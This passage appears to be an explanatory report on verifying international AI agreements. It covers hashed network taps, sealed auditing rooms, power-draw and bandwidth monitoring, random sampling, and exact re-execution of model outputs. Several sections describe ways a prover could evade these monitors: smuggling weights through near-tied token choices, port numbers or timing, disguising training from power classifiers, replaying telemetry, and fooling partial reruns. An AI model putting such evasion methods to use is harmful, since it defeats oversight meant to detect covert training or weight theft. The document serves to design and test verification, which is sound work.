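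Ansari would set a lower standard, under which AI hardware should show whether someone has tampered with it but need not resist every attack by a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency's seals work this way. They show whether someone has opened a nuclear store, but they aren't strong enough to keep a government out of its own stores. This standard works against the covert adversary in Shavit's framework, who cheats only if it can still appear compliant. It protects the prover less well, because a hidden circuit can leak the prover's weights without breaking a seal.

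The case for attested hardware is much stronger inside one country. An American regulator checking an American company has little reason to think that NVIDIA would forge reports for a customer, and could demand the design files if it became suspicious. The company could still attack its own servers with $1,000 of equipment, but its technicians would have to keep quiet and it would risk prosecution. Ansari suggests starting with the H100's existing counters where companies cooperate, and moving to sealed guarantee processors where the regulator needs more assurance. A European regulator would have less reason to trust American chips than an American regulator, but more than a rival country would.

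The evidence so far favours those who doubt that rivals can trust these chips. Baker and colleagues say today's chips might prove secure enough, but they think on-chip verification will probably contain flaws that can't be repaired without a major government effort, perhaps including replacing millions of chips. Keeping the chips in guarded rooms deals with the cheap attacks, but there is no accepted solution to hidden changes made in the factory.

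A test could narrow the disagreement. American and Chinese engineers would agree on an open design for a guarantee processor and order a few hundred copies. Each side would secretly have some copies altered during manufacture, in any way it chose, and the other would try to identify them using scans and the design files. Both sides' best attackers would then spend several months with finished servers in a guarded room, trying to extract a signing key or obtain a false certificate without being detected.

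If either side failed to find the altered chips, or lost a key without noticing, the design would be unfit for an agreement between them. A pass would be harder to interpret, because a state with a very good attack might save it for later. Each government would therefore want to repeat the test in private with its own attackers, who would have no reason to hold back.

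## Hashed network records checked inside a sealed facility

Rival states don't need a chip they both trust if each can check the evidence on its own computer. But both computers then need access to the secret records, which neither state may take away. The most detailed plan for this is a working draft that MIRI published in June 2026. Its author is Naci Cankaya of MIRI's technical governance team, who also led the paper specifying the recording device.

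Network taps would give the verifier only hashes of the data centre's traffic. The verifier would later select some of these hashes, and computers in a sealed room in the same building would examine the matching records. Only a verdict that all the computers agreed on would leave the room. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

This design's main advantage is that it would work with chips already in use. An American company could keep its NVIDIA chips, and China wouldn't have to trust the chips' own reports. Nobody has built the system, but Cankaya's targets are for the extra equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy.

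### One request passes the tap

Suppose a user asks an American company's chatbot whether sertraline is safe in pregnancy. The chatbot runs in a data centre in Texas, and China is the verifier. The question arrives encrypted. A gateway inside the building decrypts it and sends it along a cable to the AI chips, and the tap on that cable copies it.

Cankaya and colleagues put the tap at the boundary of the data centre. MIRI's draft suggests the boundary could instead enclose a group of a few hundred chips. Chips working on the same answer exchange huge amounts of data, and this traffic would stay inside the group, so the tap would only have to handle prompts, answers, files and engineers' commands. But it would miss any data sent between chips in the group, a limitation Cankaya describes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

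The tap hashes data in fixed groups of packets, the small units that networks carry, and can't distinguish a medical question from a software update. Cankaya wants it to be a simple circuit that nobody can reprogram, because it handles every customer's data in readable form and has to be almost impossible to hack.

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. The reply about sertraline is 120 tokens long, and a 70-token reply to another customer follows it. The first hash covers all of the first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second, so checking it would also bring the other customer's conversation into the sealed room.

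Grouping the packets also makes it harder for China to work out a reply by hashing guesses. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as specialised Bitcoin-mining hardware could try 5.2 × 10^20 guesses a month, enough to recover about seven tokens of ordinary text. Guessing 100 packets at once would be infeasible, but China might still recognise a large file if it had its own copy.

The hash leaves through an optical fibre, and a splitter on the fibre gives the company a copy. The company compares this copy with a hash calculated from its own record of the traffic, which confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. Each side notes when the hash arrived, because if the tap sent the time, it could hide information in the last digits.

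The company then has to keep the reply, or be able to reproduce it exactly, for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would need at most 1,260 petabytes of storage a year for this. Hard drives to hold that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. Most of the data is repeated formatting around each token, so the actual amount could be far lower.

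The company also writes a manifest, an index of what each stretch of hashes contains. It can give China a version with labels such as "reply" and "file download", which would help China choose what to check. China would also learn from the labels how many replies the company was sending.

### Three computers in a sealed room

A month later, China names the hash that covers the sertraline reply. Its request enters the auditing environment through a one-way data link. The company supplies both conversations, the model's weights and the details of how its chips did the calculation.

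MIRI's draft puts three small clusters in the room, with no network connections except the controlled links. The prover trusts one cluster, China trusts another and a third party trusts the last. They should come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible, so that a single flaw can't defeat all three. Each cluster receives the same data and goes through the same steps:

1. It hashes the company's records and compares the results with the hashes that China named.
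2. It reassembles the packets into prompts and replies and checks them against the manifest.
3. It runs the declared model on each prompt and compares the result with the recorded reply.
4. It checks whether the rules allowed the work, for example whether the model is on an approved list.

The clusters then compare their verdicts. If they all find that the work was permitted, the room might release only the hash that China named, to show that it passed. If they all find a violation, the room could release the hashes of the suspicious records. If they disagree, the room releases nothing, and the disagreement starts an investigation.

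Both clusters must report the same result, so either side can block a result but can't invent one. China can't use its cluster to accuse the company falsely, and the American side can't clear a forbidden workload by itself. The American side could still refuse to confirm a real violation. The third party's verdict might then help investigators decide whom to believe, but Cankaya leaves the rules for an investigation to later work.

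If the company can't produce a record, or produces one that doesn't match its hash, it fails the check. A rerun that gives a different reply is harder to interpret, because the company may have lied about the model or the equipment may have malfunctioned.

### Splitters, one-way links and a simple comparer

The only parts both sides have to trust contain no computing circuits. The simplest optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one continues into both. An inspector can examine it under a microscope. If that isn't enough, inspectors could remove a splitter without warning and take it apart in a laboratory.

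The one-way link has a laser at the sending end and a light sensor at the receiving end. The receiving end has no laser, so it has no ordinary way to reply. The company can also put splitters on the link and watch for light travelling the wrong way.

China's tap could gradually leak a trade secret through the timing of correct hashes, by sending a hash slightly late to signal a 1. The company therefore passes the hashes through its own relay, which turns the light into electrical signals and then sends new light on its own schedule. This removes the delays and any hidden changes in the light itself.

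China now has to check that the relay hasn't altered the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to China's tap for comparison. If the tap finds a difference, it must be able to raise an alarm that the company can't block. MIRI's draft lists this alarm as an open problem and suggests that the tap could sign a running summary of its hashes, which would reveal any hashes the company had dropped.

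Running a large language model in the sealed room takes powerful chips that nobody can fully inspect. Cankaya would therefore divide each cluster into two machines. The instructor, a small, simple machine, holds the company's claimed result. It sends the prompt, weights and settings to the executor, a fast, ordinary machine that reruns the calculation, and then compares the two results. The executor never receives the claimed result, so even if hacked, it can match that result only by doing the calculation. China could use NVIDIA chips for the rerun while relying on its own, much simpler hardware for the comparison.

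### Stopping the prover from smuggling results out

The taps are meant to stop a company from getting the results of hidden work out of the data centre, though they don't directly stop it from doing that work on its chips. One way to smuggle information is through port numbers, which computers use to keep track of their connections. An outside computer that makes 1,000 connections a second, choosing port 5000 for a 0 and port 5001 for a 1, can send about 10 MB a day into the data centre. Computers inside can send messages out the same way.

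The Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues designed, combines the tap with equipment that replaces these numbers with random ones. The two sides generate the random numbers together so that neither can hide messages in them. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, so neither can steer the result. The device then writes a 1 wherever the two numbers' digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the company's number is 1011 and China's is 0110, the result is 1101. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most signals in their timing.

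The model's answers can leak much more data. A company could encode a message by choosing between words to which the model assigns almost equal probability. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that checks which tolerate small numerical differences would still let through about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the company controls every answer. Preventing the leak would require reruns that reproduce each answer exactly.

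A company could also send data out by radio or through the power lines. MIRI's draft says that limiting such leaks to the low thousands of bits a second is much more achievable than blocking them completely, and suggests filters, enclosures and jamming. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out the same one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

### Warheads, and a data centre on neutral ground

MIRI's draft cites CIVET and TRIS as precedents. Both are information barriers, which examine a nuclear warhead and show the inspector only the result of a test. CIVET analyses radiation detector readings and reports only whether the object passed, using jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware to perform one operation on a compressed version of the radiation spectrum.

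These systems are good precedents for releasing a verdict without the measurement, but weaker precedents for the computing that produces the verdict. A device that runs one fixed test can be simple enough for both sides to inspect, whereas an auditing environment has to run whole language models and accept new screening software when the rules change. Cankaya therefore relies on separate computers that check one another.

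*Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had already proposed hashing network traffic and checking the records later. Under its plan, the rival states would build, run and guard a neutral data centre together. The American company would submit its records there, China could bring secret tests, and neither side would see the other's data. Both sides would inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

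States could guard one shared, neutral data centre more easily than a sealed room at every site. But each company's secrets would have to leave its own building, and a single breach might expose many companies. The Oxford report also says that nobody can feasibly verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip. The neutral data centre would probably need such chips to run frontier models. Cankaya's three clusters would avoid this problem, and states could install them in a neutral data centre instead of the prover's.

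According to the Oxford report, verification hardware outside the AI chip would likely be much quicker to introduce than new features on the chip. Engineers might design, build and deploy it in as little as several months, whereas new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of all AI chips. The report also notes many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of hashing traffic at scale, so its estimate is more believable for a prototype than for a whole country's data centres.

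### Working parts and paper designs

Many of the parts exist in some form, but nobody has put them together.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial devices, including 60 that Germany's main stock exchange used to record its traffic | A tap that two hostile states can both rely on |
| Removal of hidden messages from traffic | A network switch that researchers at Rice University reprogrammed | A fixed circuit that does the same job |
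| Secure Gateway Device | A software simulation | The device itself |
| Releasing results only after a second machine checks them | Simulations and a small prototype with one trusted checker | A version with three clusters that distrust one another |
| Memory wipes | Tests on a small computer and a server | A wipe of a whole data-centre system |
| Auditing environment | A design | A prototype |

The gateway simulation handled about 39 million bits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a data centre with 100,000 GPUs to send out up to about 320 billion bits a second, more than 8,000 times as much. They calculate that 12 hashing circuits on a chip costing about $4,000 could handle 410 billion bits a second, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. They expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months to build.

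A company could keep a secret training run inside the data centre, storing its progress in the chips' memory for weeks before trying to get the result past the network taps. Memory wipes would address this. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes an engineering firm's attempts to erase everything a machine holds and prove that nothing remains.

The verifier sends a random starting value, and the machine uses it to fill its memory with hashes that depend on earlier hashes. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. If the machine had kept a secret file in one of those locations, it would have to recreate the missing hash before the deadline. The processor that Amodo tested can calculate about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, and Amodo arranged the chain so that recreating a missing hash takes at least 65,536. Hardware only 1.6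 times as fast could do that in time. But an honest machine should need far less than a millisecond to reply, so the verifier could shorten the deadline.

Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory, along with an attached drive. From later tests on NVIDIA H200s, it estimates that wiping a tray of newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes without the disks and more than 24 hours with the tray's 15 terabytes of disk storage. The test drive was advertised as writing 4,000 MB a second but averaged about 160, and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill one terabyte.

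All the memory must be full at once, or the prover could move a secret file from one part to another. Keeping the disks outside the monitored racks might avoid the delay, and Amodo plans to study such layouts. It expects less than 1 GiB to remain unwiped, because the machine needs some software to run. But 1 GiB can still hold a model with a billion one-byte weights.

According to MIRI's draft, Amodo has also compared types of network tap for reliability, delay and the amount of light they need. It is now studying whether splitters work on the fastest links inside a data centre, which carry 53 to 112 billion symbols a second. Splitting a beam makes each copy dimmer, and these links may have little light to spare. If the splitters work, taps could record the traffic between chips as well as the traffic that leaves the group.

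None of these tests involved an attacker with a government's resources. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo's review of the field ranks adversarial validation, which tests whether a system withstands attack, among the least developed areas. Lucid sells verification technology and is promoting its own test programme, but Cankaya also calls for more test attacks on the designs. A state could buy the same equipment and practise on it in secret until an attack worked reliably, but it would then have to get past every layer of the real system at once.

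### Leaks, installation and ambiguous faults

The design suits inference better than training. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so the taps would have to surround the entire cluster or sit on its fastest internal links. A reader of MIRI's draft asked whether the design would rule out training runs spread over several data centres. Cankaya replied that the verifier could record randomly chosen links between the sites, and that future clusters would probably be large enough to make such runs unnecessary. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. Taps at an inference site could still expose secret training there, because the new model's weights or answers would have to pass through them to leave the site. Cankaya accepts that undeclared data centres are a separate problem.

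Secrets could leak from any auditing environment. China's computers would be working on American weights and conversations, and a few leaked bits might reveal whether a company used a particular training method. Cankaya replies that the room could be as small as three server racks, so guards could watch it far more closely than a whole data centre. Using fewer, shared rooms would leave fewer places to guard, but companies would need a safe way to send their records there. The draft lets the states decide whether to share rooms.

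Installing the equipment also creates security risks. A prover with access to the cables could route traffic around a tap, and a verifier could hide a transmitter in the computers it supplied. The electricity supply could also carry signals. Cankaya proposes guards, cameras, radio sensors and random inspections, with inspectors from different backgrounds who could watch one another. But the draft doesn't explain how to install or power the equipment securely, so its target of weeks or months looks optimistic.

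Even a perfectly installed system would produce ambiguous faults. A hash might not match because the company cheated, a cosmic ray changed a bit in memory, or the checking software had an error. The agreement would soon collapse if China treated every mismatch as a violation, but if it learned to ignore them, the company could pass off cheating as a malfunction. Cankaya proposes testing the system to find out how often honest equipment fails, then agreeing on a series of investigations that each reveal a little more. The two sides would also limit how many faults they tolerated, since a verifier could cause faults on purpose to leak information.

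One reader thought this underestimated the problem, because software that judges whether a conversation broke the rules will raise false alarms, and a cheater could keep its violations rare enough to hide among them. This objection is serious for rules about how people use a model, but much weaker for a rule about which models a company may run, because checking whether a model is on an approved list requires no judgement.

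## Measuring only power, bandwidth and other outside signals

An auditing environment needs guards and rival sets of computers because model weights and user conversations pass through it. Neither passes through a power meter on a server's supply cable. Someone who stole a year of readings from an ordinary meter would learn how much electricity the server used, but couldn't use them to copy a model or read a conversation. Verifying a limit on network speed could reveal even less, because inspectors would only have to check the cables.

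These measures would also work with existing chips. Baker and colleagues list off-chip sensors among the methods that states could retrofit. A meter's readings can also reach the verifier without passing through any hardware the prover controls. But indirect methods are hard to make robust against cheating, according to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report.

### Recognising training from its power use

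Inference involves only a forward pass through the model. A training step adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and a weight update, which mostly moves numbers in and out of memory. The chip's power use dips briefly during each update.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to recognise training from nine readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of runs as training or not training, but it mistook about 3% of the non-training runs for training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 chips in a data centre with 10,000 chips doing only inference. A regulator could make the classifier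 less sensitive, but it would then miss more training.

The researchers spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% on types of disguise it had not been trained on, but was between 43% and 87% on the hardest ones. These results assume that the readings are genuine. The prover's own software collects them, and it could replay readings from a permitted job while a forbidden one ran. Preventing this would take tamper-resistant hardware, which again raises the problem of whose chip to trust.

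A verifier could use its own sensor instead. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of an H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen.

The researchers then tested four disguises, each time training the classifier on three and testing it on the fourth. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. Its detection rate for the remaining disguise was 48–88%, depending on the model, or at least 98% with an extra rule. The 98% figure is weaker evidence because the researchers added the rule to catch that disguise. But all four disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so a cheater would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to train at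 the original speed. All these measurements came from a single H200, and a real data centre has thousands of chips.

Even a better sensor would raise some false alarms, because other work can draw power in the same pattern as training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulated five kinds of work that trained no model but whose power use rose and fell as it does in training. One was an inference service whose requests arrived in regular bursts. All three detection rules the paper tested labelled all five as training in at least 97% of cases. An alarm therefore shows only that a chip's power use has the rhythm of training. That may be enough to justify a closer inspection, but it is weak grounds for accusing another state of breaking a treaty.

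The verifier could also check whether a chip's power use matches the work the prover declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a check that learns only from examples of the declared work and flags anything unusual, so the verifier needn't predict how a cheater would behave. Some evidence suggests that such a check could work for models it hasn't seen. In *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a system that had learned only from the training of Meta's Llama models found the training of Qwen models similar, and found inference and the training of an image-recognition network much less so. But the verifier would first need genuine examples of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving the verifier temporary access to the code, though a prover might object to that almost as much as to an inspection.

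### Links too slow for training

An agreement could also make large training runs impractical. When groups of chips train a model together, they have to keep sharing changes to its weights. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to the outside. The slow links would have enough capacity for text but too little for training updates.

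Suppose a company wants to train a model with 400 billion weights, about the size of Llama 4 Maverick. An update contains one number for each weight, so at two bytes per number it takes up 800 GB, or 6.4 trillion bits. Text is much smaller. If every chip in a 128-chip pod wrote 2,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, the pod would send out about 8 million bits a second.

Suppose the agreement allows each pod 100 million bits a second, which leaves plenty of room for prompts and busy periods. At that rate, sending one update would take 64,000 seconds, or nearly 18 hours. A training run with 100,000 steps would spend about 200 years sending updates.

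A pod could still train a model without using the outside link, but its 128 H100s would take about two and a half years to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the imagined agreement. Finishing in 100 days would take about nine pods, and the slow links are meant to stop them from working together.

The limit is much weaker if the pods don't have to share every update. In some forms of distributed training, each group of chips trains separately for many steps, then shares the total change. If the pods did this every 500 steps, their 200 exchanges would take 148 days. Compressing each number from 16 bits to four would cut that to 37 days. The resulting model might be worse, or need more computation to reach the same quality, but the link would no longer prevent the run.

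If the agreement reduced the limit to 10 million bits a second, the same exchanges would take about a year. However, the pod's answers already need 8 million bits a second, so its customers would probably notice. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, could also make the limit less effective, because much of the work is generating text that fits easily through a slow link.

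Slow links would inconvenience honest companies too. Loading a new model with 400 billion weights into a pod at 100 megabits per second would take about nine hours, even at one byte per weight. Services that process video would need far more bandwidth than a chatbot.

Scher and Thiergart still consider bandwidth limits especially promising, because they would probably require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. Inspectors would need to visit the site to check that nobody had added another cable. Scher and Thiergart also warn that distributed training could combine many groups of around 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

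### How much work a power reading can rule out

Power readings could also help with compute accounting, showing that declared workloads add up to everything the chips could have done. Every operation uses energy, so a data centre's total energy use sets an upper limit on how much computing it could have done. Baker and colleagues propose estimating that energy use with power meters and comparing it with the prover's declarations, after checking that the declared work was real.

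The energy a chip uses per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on NVIDIA's A100, depending mostly on the chip's number format. Even within one standard 16-bit format, the range was 1.10 to 2.19. The verifier must therefore accept a reading high enough for honest work that uses a lot of energy per operation, even if the declared work used little. The difference could have powered hidden work.

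The researchers turned this uncertainty into an upper bound on hidden work. They measured it as a fraction of the most work the chip could do in its declared format over the same period. If the declared work takes up a fraction *h* of that capacity, their measurements give roughly

hidden work ≤ 2.14*h* + 0.26 and hidden work ≤ 2(1 − *h*).

The first limit comes from energy. More declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it should have used, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the power the chip draws when idle. The second limit comes from time, because hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. That free time is multiplied by two because the A100 can do simpler arithmetic twice as fast. The worst case is at *h* = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16.

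A power reading therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The calculation assumes the worst value for every uncertain quantity at once, so it doesn't show that anyone can actually hide that much. In an experiment, the researchers matched the energy use of an honest run while doing hidden work equal to 41% of capacity. The true maximum for the A100 they studied is therefore between 41% and 116% if the verifier knows only the power reading and the format of the declared work.

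More information lowers the upper bound. Each row below keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| The verifier has re-executed the declared work and observed the original chip's clock speed and memory use | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the cheaper of two language-model components that the researchers tested | 0.071 |
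| The chip was already in use and not starting cold | 0.059 |

The second row also assumes that the verifier's chips use almost the same energy as the prover's. The bound in the first row falls from 1.16 to 0.66 if hidden work has to use 16-bit arithmetic, which the researchers consider highly likely for training a frontier model.

Even the lowest bound could matter in a large data centre. If it applied to 10,000 H100s, each performing 10^15 operations a second, hidden work using 5.9% of their capacity would reach 10^25 operations in about 196 days. At 66% of capacity, it would take less than 18 days. Kimpson and colleagues haven't shown that their results apply to a whole facility, where the prover can also choose how to divide the declared work among the chips. They measured energy with the A100's built-in counter. An outside meter would also pick up the electricity used for cooling and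 power conversion, which would make the bound looser.

Lowering the bound also undermines the case for collecting less, because getting from 1.16 to 0.34 requires the verifier to re-execute the declared work using the weights and the users' prompts or the training data. Rivals would need a sealed facility to do this. They would also need to observe the chip's clock speed, which no verifier currently has a usable way to do. Without the clock speed, re-execution leaves the bound at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might eventually pick it up, but for now a power meter is much more useful as an extra check on other evidence than as a replacement for it.

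### Rules about amounts and rules about content

Power and bandwidth measurements are best suited to checking rules about how much computing a prover does, or whether its chips do any training at all. They are of very little use for checking rules on content, because a chip could use the same amount of power whether a model was explaining the risks of sertraline or helping someone make a virus more dangerous. A verifier would also have trouble using these measurements to tell an approved model from a copy retrained to ignore its safety rules.

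*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even accurate totals would not be enough against covert AI development, because the amount of training, or its share of all computing, reveals little about whether a prover complied. This objection is strong when an agreement permits some training runs and bans others, but weaker when it bans all large training runs, since the verifier then doesn't need to know what the model is for. Slow links could make such runs harder, and power readings could show where to look, with a sealed facility examining only the suspicious cases. This would expose fewer user records to checking, but the states would still have to build the facility.

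### Secrets in a power trace

Detailed measurements can reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical side channels to recover the architectures and weights of neural networks. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from the pattern of which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handled each token. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study that worked out a network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, where Gargiulo and Kulp also placed their sensor. A treaty could therefore give a foreign government a legal way to collect the signals a thief would want.

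The verifier could reduce this risk by taking fewer readings. Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, barely affected their classifier. Rahman and Tajdari needed only one set of readings a second, though they used nine kinds of measurement and longer recordings for their main results. They describe their data as privacy-preserving because it contains no weights, training data or training settings, but leaving these out doesn't show that nobody could infer them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signs of activity without trusting the chip's own reports, and warns that monitoring must not leak a model's architecture or training data.

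Even slow readings would show when a service was busy, and perhaps how fast its business was growing. The prover could keep the raw readings on site and let a sealed device release only an alarm or an all-clear. Both sides would have to trust the device, but it could be much simpler than the computers needed to rerun a language model.

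## Whether checking a random sample is enough, and what each check costs

Re-executing every request would take about as many chips as answering them did, and it would bring every customer's conversation into the sealed room. A verifier can avoid both by checking a random sample. If a data centre answers a billion requests a day and the verifier checks 3,000 of them, the chance that a machine will examine any given request is about one in 333,000. The company still has to keep every record until the verifier chooses the sample, because it can't know in advance which ones it will have to produce.

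### The odds of catching a cheat

If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a fraction *f* of the records are false, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records include no false ones is (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1% of records are false, 300 checks will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If 0.1% are false, it takes about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. The size of the data centre hardly matters as long as it has far more records than the verifier checks.

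The verifier may need fewer checks. Deterring a cheater that has four times as much to gain as to lose requires an 80% chance of detection, which takes about 1,600 checks when 0.1% of records are false. A company that keeps cheating also faces a new random sample every day. With 3,000 checks a day, a company that falsifies one record in 10,000 has a 26% chance of being caught on the first day and a 95% chance of being caught within ten days. MIRI's draft relies on this repeated sampling, because a cheater has to escape detection every time to stay hidden.

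Sampling is bad at catching a violation that happens only once. Suppose an approved model gives one customer instructions for making a virus more dangerous, and the company labels the reply as ordinary. A sample of 3,000 requests from a billion will almost certainly miss it. If the verifier checked one request in 1,000, machines would open a million conversations a day and still have a 99.9% chance of missing that reply. To have a 95% chance of finding it, they would have to open 95% of conversations. Sampling is therefore much better for enforcing rules that a cheater would have to break many times to gain much, such as a ban on serving an unapproved model.

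The formula assumes that the company commits to its records before the sample is drawn and that neither side can influence which records are drawn. A verifier who could choose freely might keep picking the same customer's records. The two sides could prevent this by using a coin-flip protocol to draw the random numbers jointly.

It also assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an open problem. A rerun repeats whatever program the company declared, so if that program also does hidden work, the outputs will still match.

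Honest records must pass, too. If one honest record in 1,000 failed, a million checks a day would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

### Why a rerun can differ from the original

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different replies to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, although it always output its most likely token. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated runs on a GPU differed from the first run on the same input.

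These differences come from rounding, which makes a floating-point sum depend on the order of the additions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces that order partly to the chip's circuits and partly to software. The A100's circuits add products in groups of eight, for example, and other generations of chip use different arrangements. The software's part of the order depends on its version and on the size of the matrices it is multiplying.

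That size depends on the batch, the requests the chip is processing together. If the question about sertraline arrives alone, the software may split a long sum into pieces to keep more of the chip busy. If it arrives with seven others, the software may add everything in one pass, and the last digit may differ.

The only unpredictable results in Cankaya's tests came from atomic additions, in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. These could explain the four mismatches in *Seal, Then Sample*, though the paper doesn't identify the cause. If a calculation uses no atomic additions, a verifier who knows the chip, the software and the batch size can in principle repeat it exactly, while one who doesn't know these things has to allow for small differences.

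### DiFR: allowing for small differences

Chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so a cheating company could blame chance for any mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues largely prevent this by having the company and the verifier use the same random seed. The software adds a random number generated from the seed to the model's score for each possible next token, then picks the token with the highest total.

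Suppose the verifier calculates totals of 5.4 for "low" and 5.3 for "small". The gap is zero if the company's reply contains "low" and 0.1 if it contains "small", a difference that rounding could easily explain. A token with a total of 2 would leave a much more suspicious gap of 3.4. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

The verifier can check a reply by feeding the whole conversation through the model at once, instead of generating the reply again. This often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does.

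The researchers tested the method on two models with 8 billion weights and on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 30 billion. They used 2,000 prompts, two types of GPU and two programs for running the models. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Scores are calculated with false alarms limited to 1%, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, while 1 is perfect.

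| What the company did wrong | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a different random seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compressed the weights to 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compressed the model's memory of the conversation to 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Made word choice slightly more random | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

DiFR missed the last fault because honest runs on different GPUs already varied too much. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the company, a few thousand tokens were enough to catch it. The researchers also made one attempt to fool DiFR by adjusting the randomness of a compressed model until its replies looked as likely, on average, as the original's. DiFR still worked, but a simpler test that measures only this likelihood became almost useless.

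Checks on a model's internal calculations can work with much less text. Ong, Ferrante and colleagues (2025) report in *TOPLOC* that one such method made no errors in their tests and ran up to 100 times faster than the original inference. Karvonen and colleagues say its single threshold misses small changes such as compression. Their own version needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. But the company has to save extra data for each token, and the check can't show that the model chose the words, because the company could produce the reply some other way and then run the declared model over it.

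DiFR's false alarms would be a serious problem under a treaty. If the verifier checked each of 3,000 replies separately with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 30. If 0.1% of the replies were false, only about three would be real violations. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the verifier would need more text to catch the same faults.

Innocent differences in settings can also look suspicious. In November 2025, the researchers checked five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to those of the full-precision model it advertised. Results from Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, probably in large part because both used an older format for conversations. The researchers warn that a large difference isn't evidence of poor quality. It would be equally weak evidence of cheating.

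### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya instead proposes recording enough about the original run to repeat it exactly. The company would log the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it usually takes one whole number per step.

Cankaya ran unmodified software on models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families. With these conditions fixed, repeated runs agreed to the last bit, except for some models with weights compressed to integers. The software for those models used atomic additions, and switching to other software solved the problem for a version of Qwen3-8B. Results were identical on separate cards of the same type and between the H100 and H200, but they differed between the A100 and H100.

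Cankaya wrote an emulator that copies each GPU's rounding on ordinary processors, so that an A100's work can be checked without an A100. In one test on Qwen3-4B, a small model, the emulator matched the GPU on all of about 71 million intermediate numbers in the attention calculations. It also reproduced the A100's complete passes through the model for texts of 32 and 250 tokens. On the H100, 37.9% of the emulator's numbers in one operation were wrong for a 100-token text, because NVIDIA's closed software added numbers in an order that the emulator didn't reproduce. This mismatch didn't occur in the tests at 250 tokens and above.

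In these results, the number of other requests in a batch could change a reply's rounding, but their contents never did. A sealed room could therefore rerun one customer's conversation alongside meaningless filler instead of opening the others. There may be exceptions. When a chip reads new prompts and writes replies in the same step, the log must also include the lengths of the texts. Karvonen and colleagues also note that in some mixture-of-experts models, other people's requests can affect which parts of the model handle a token.

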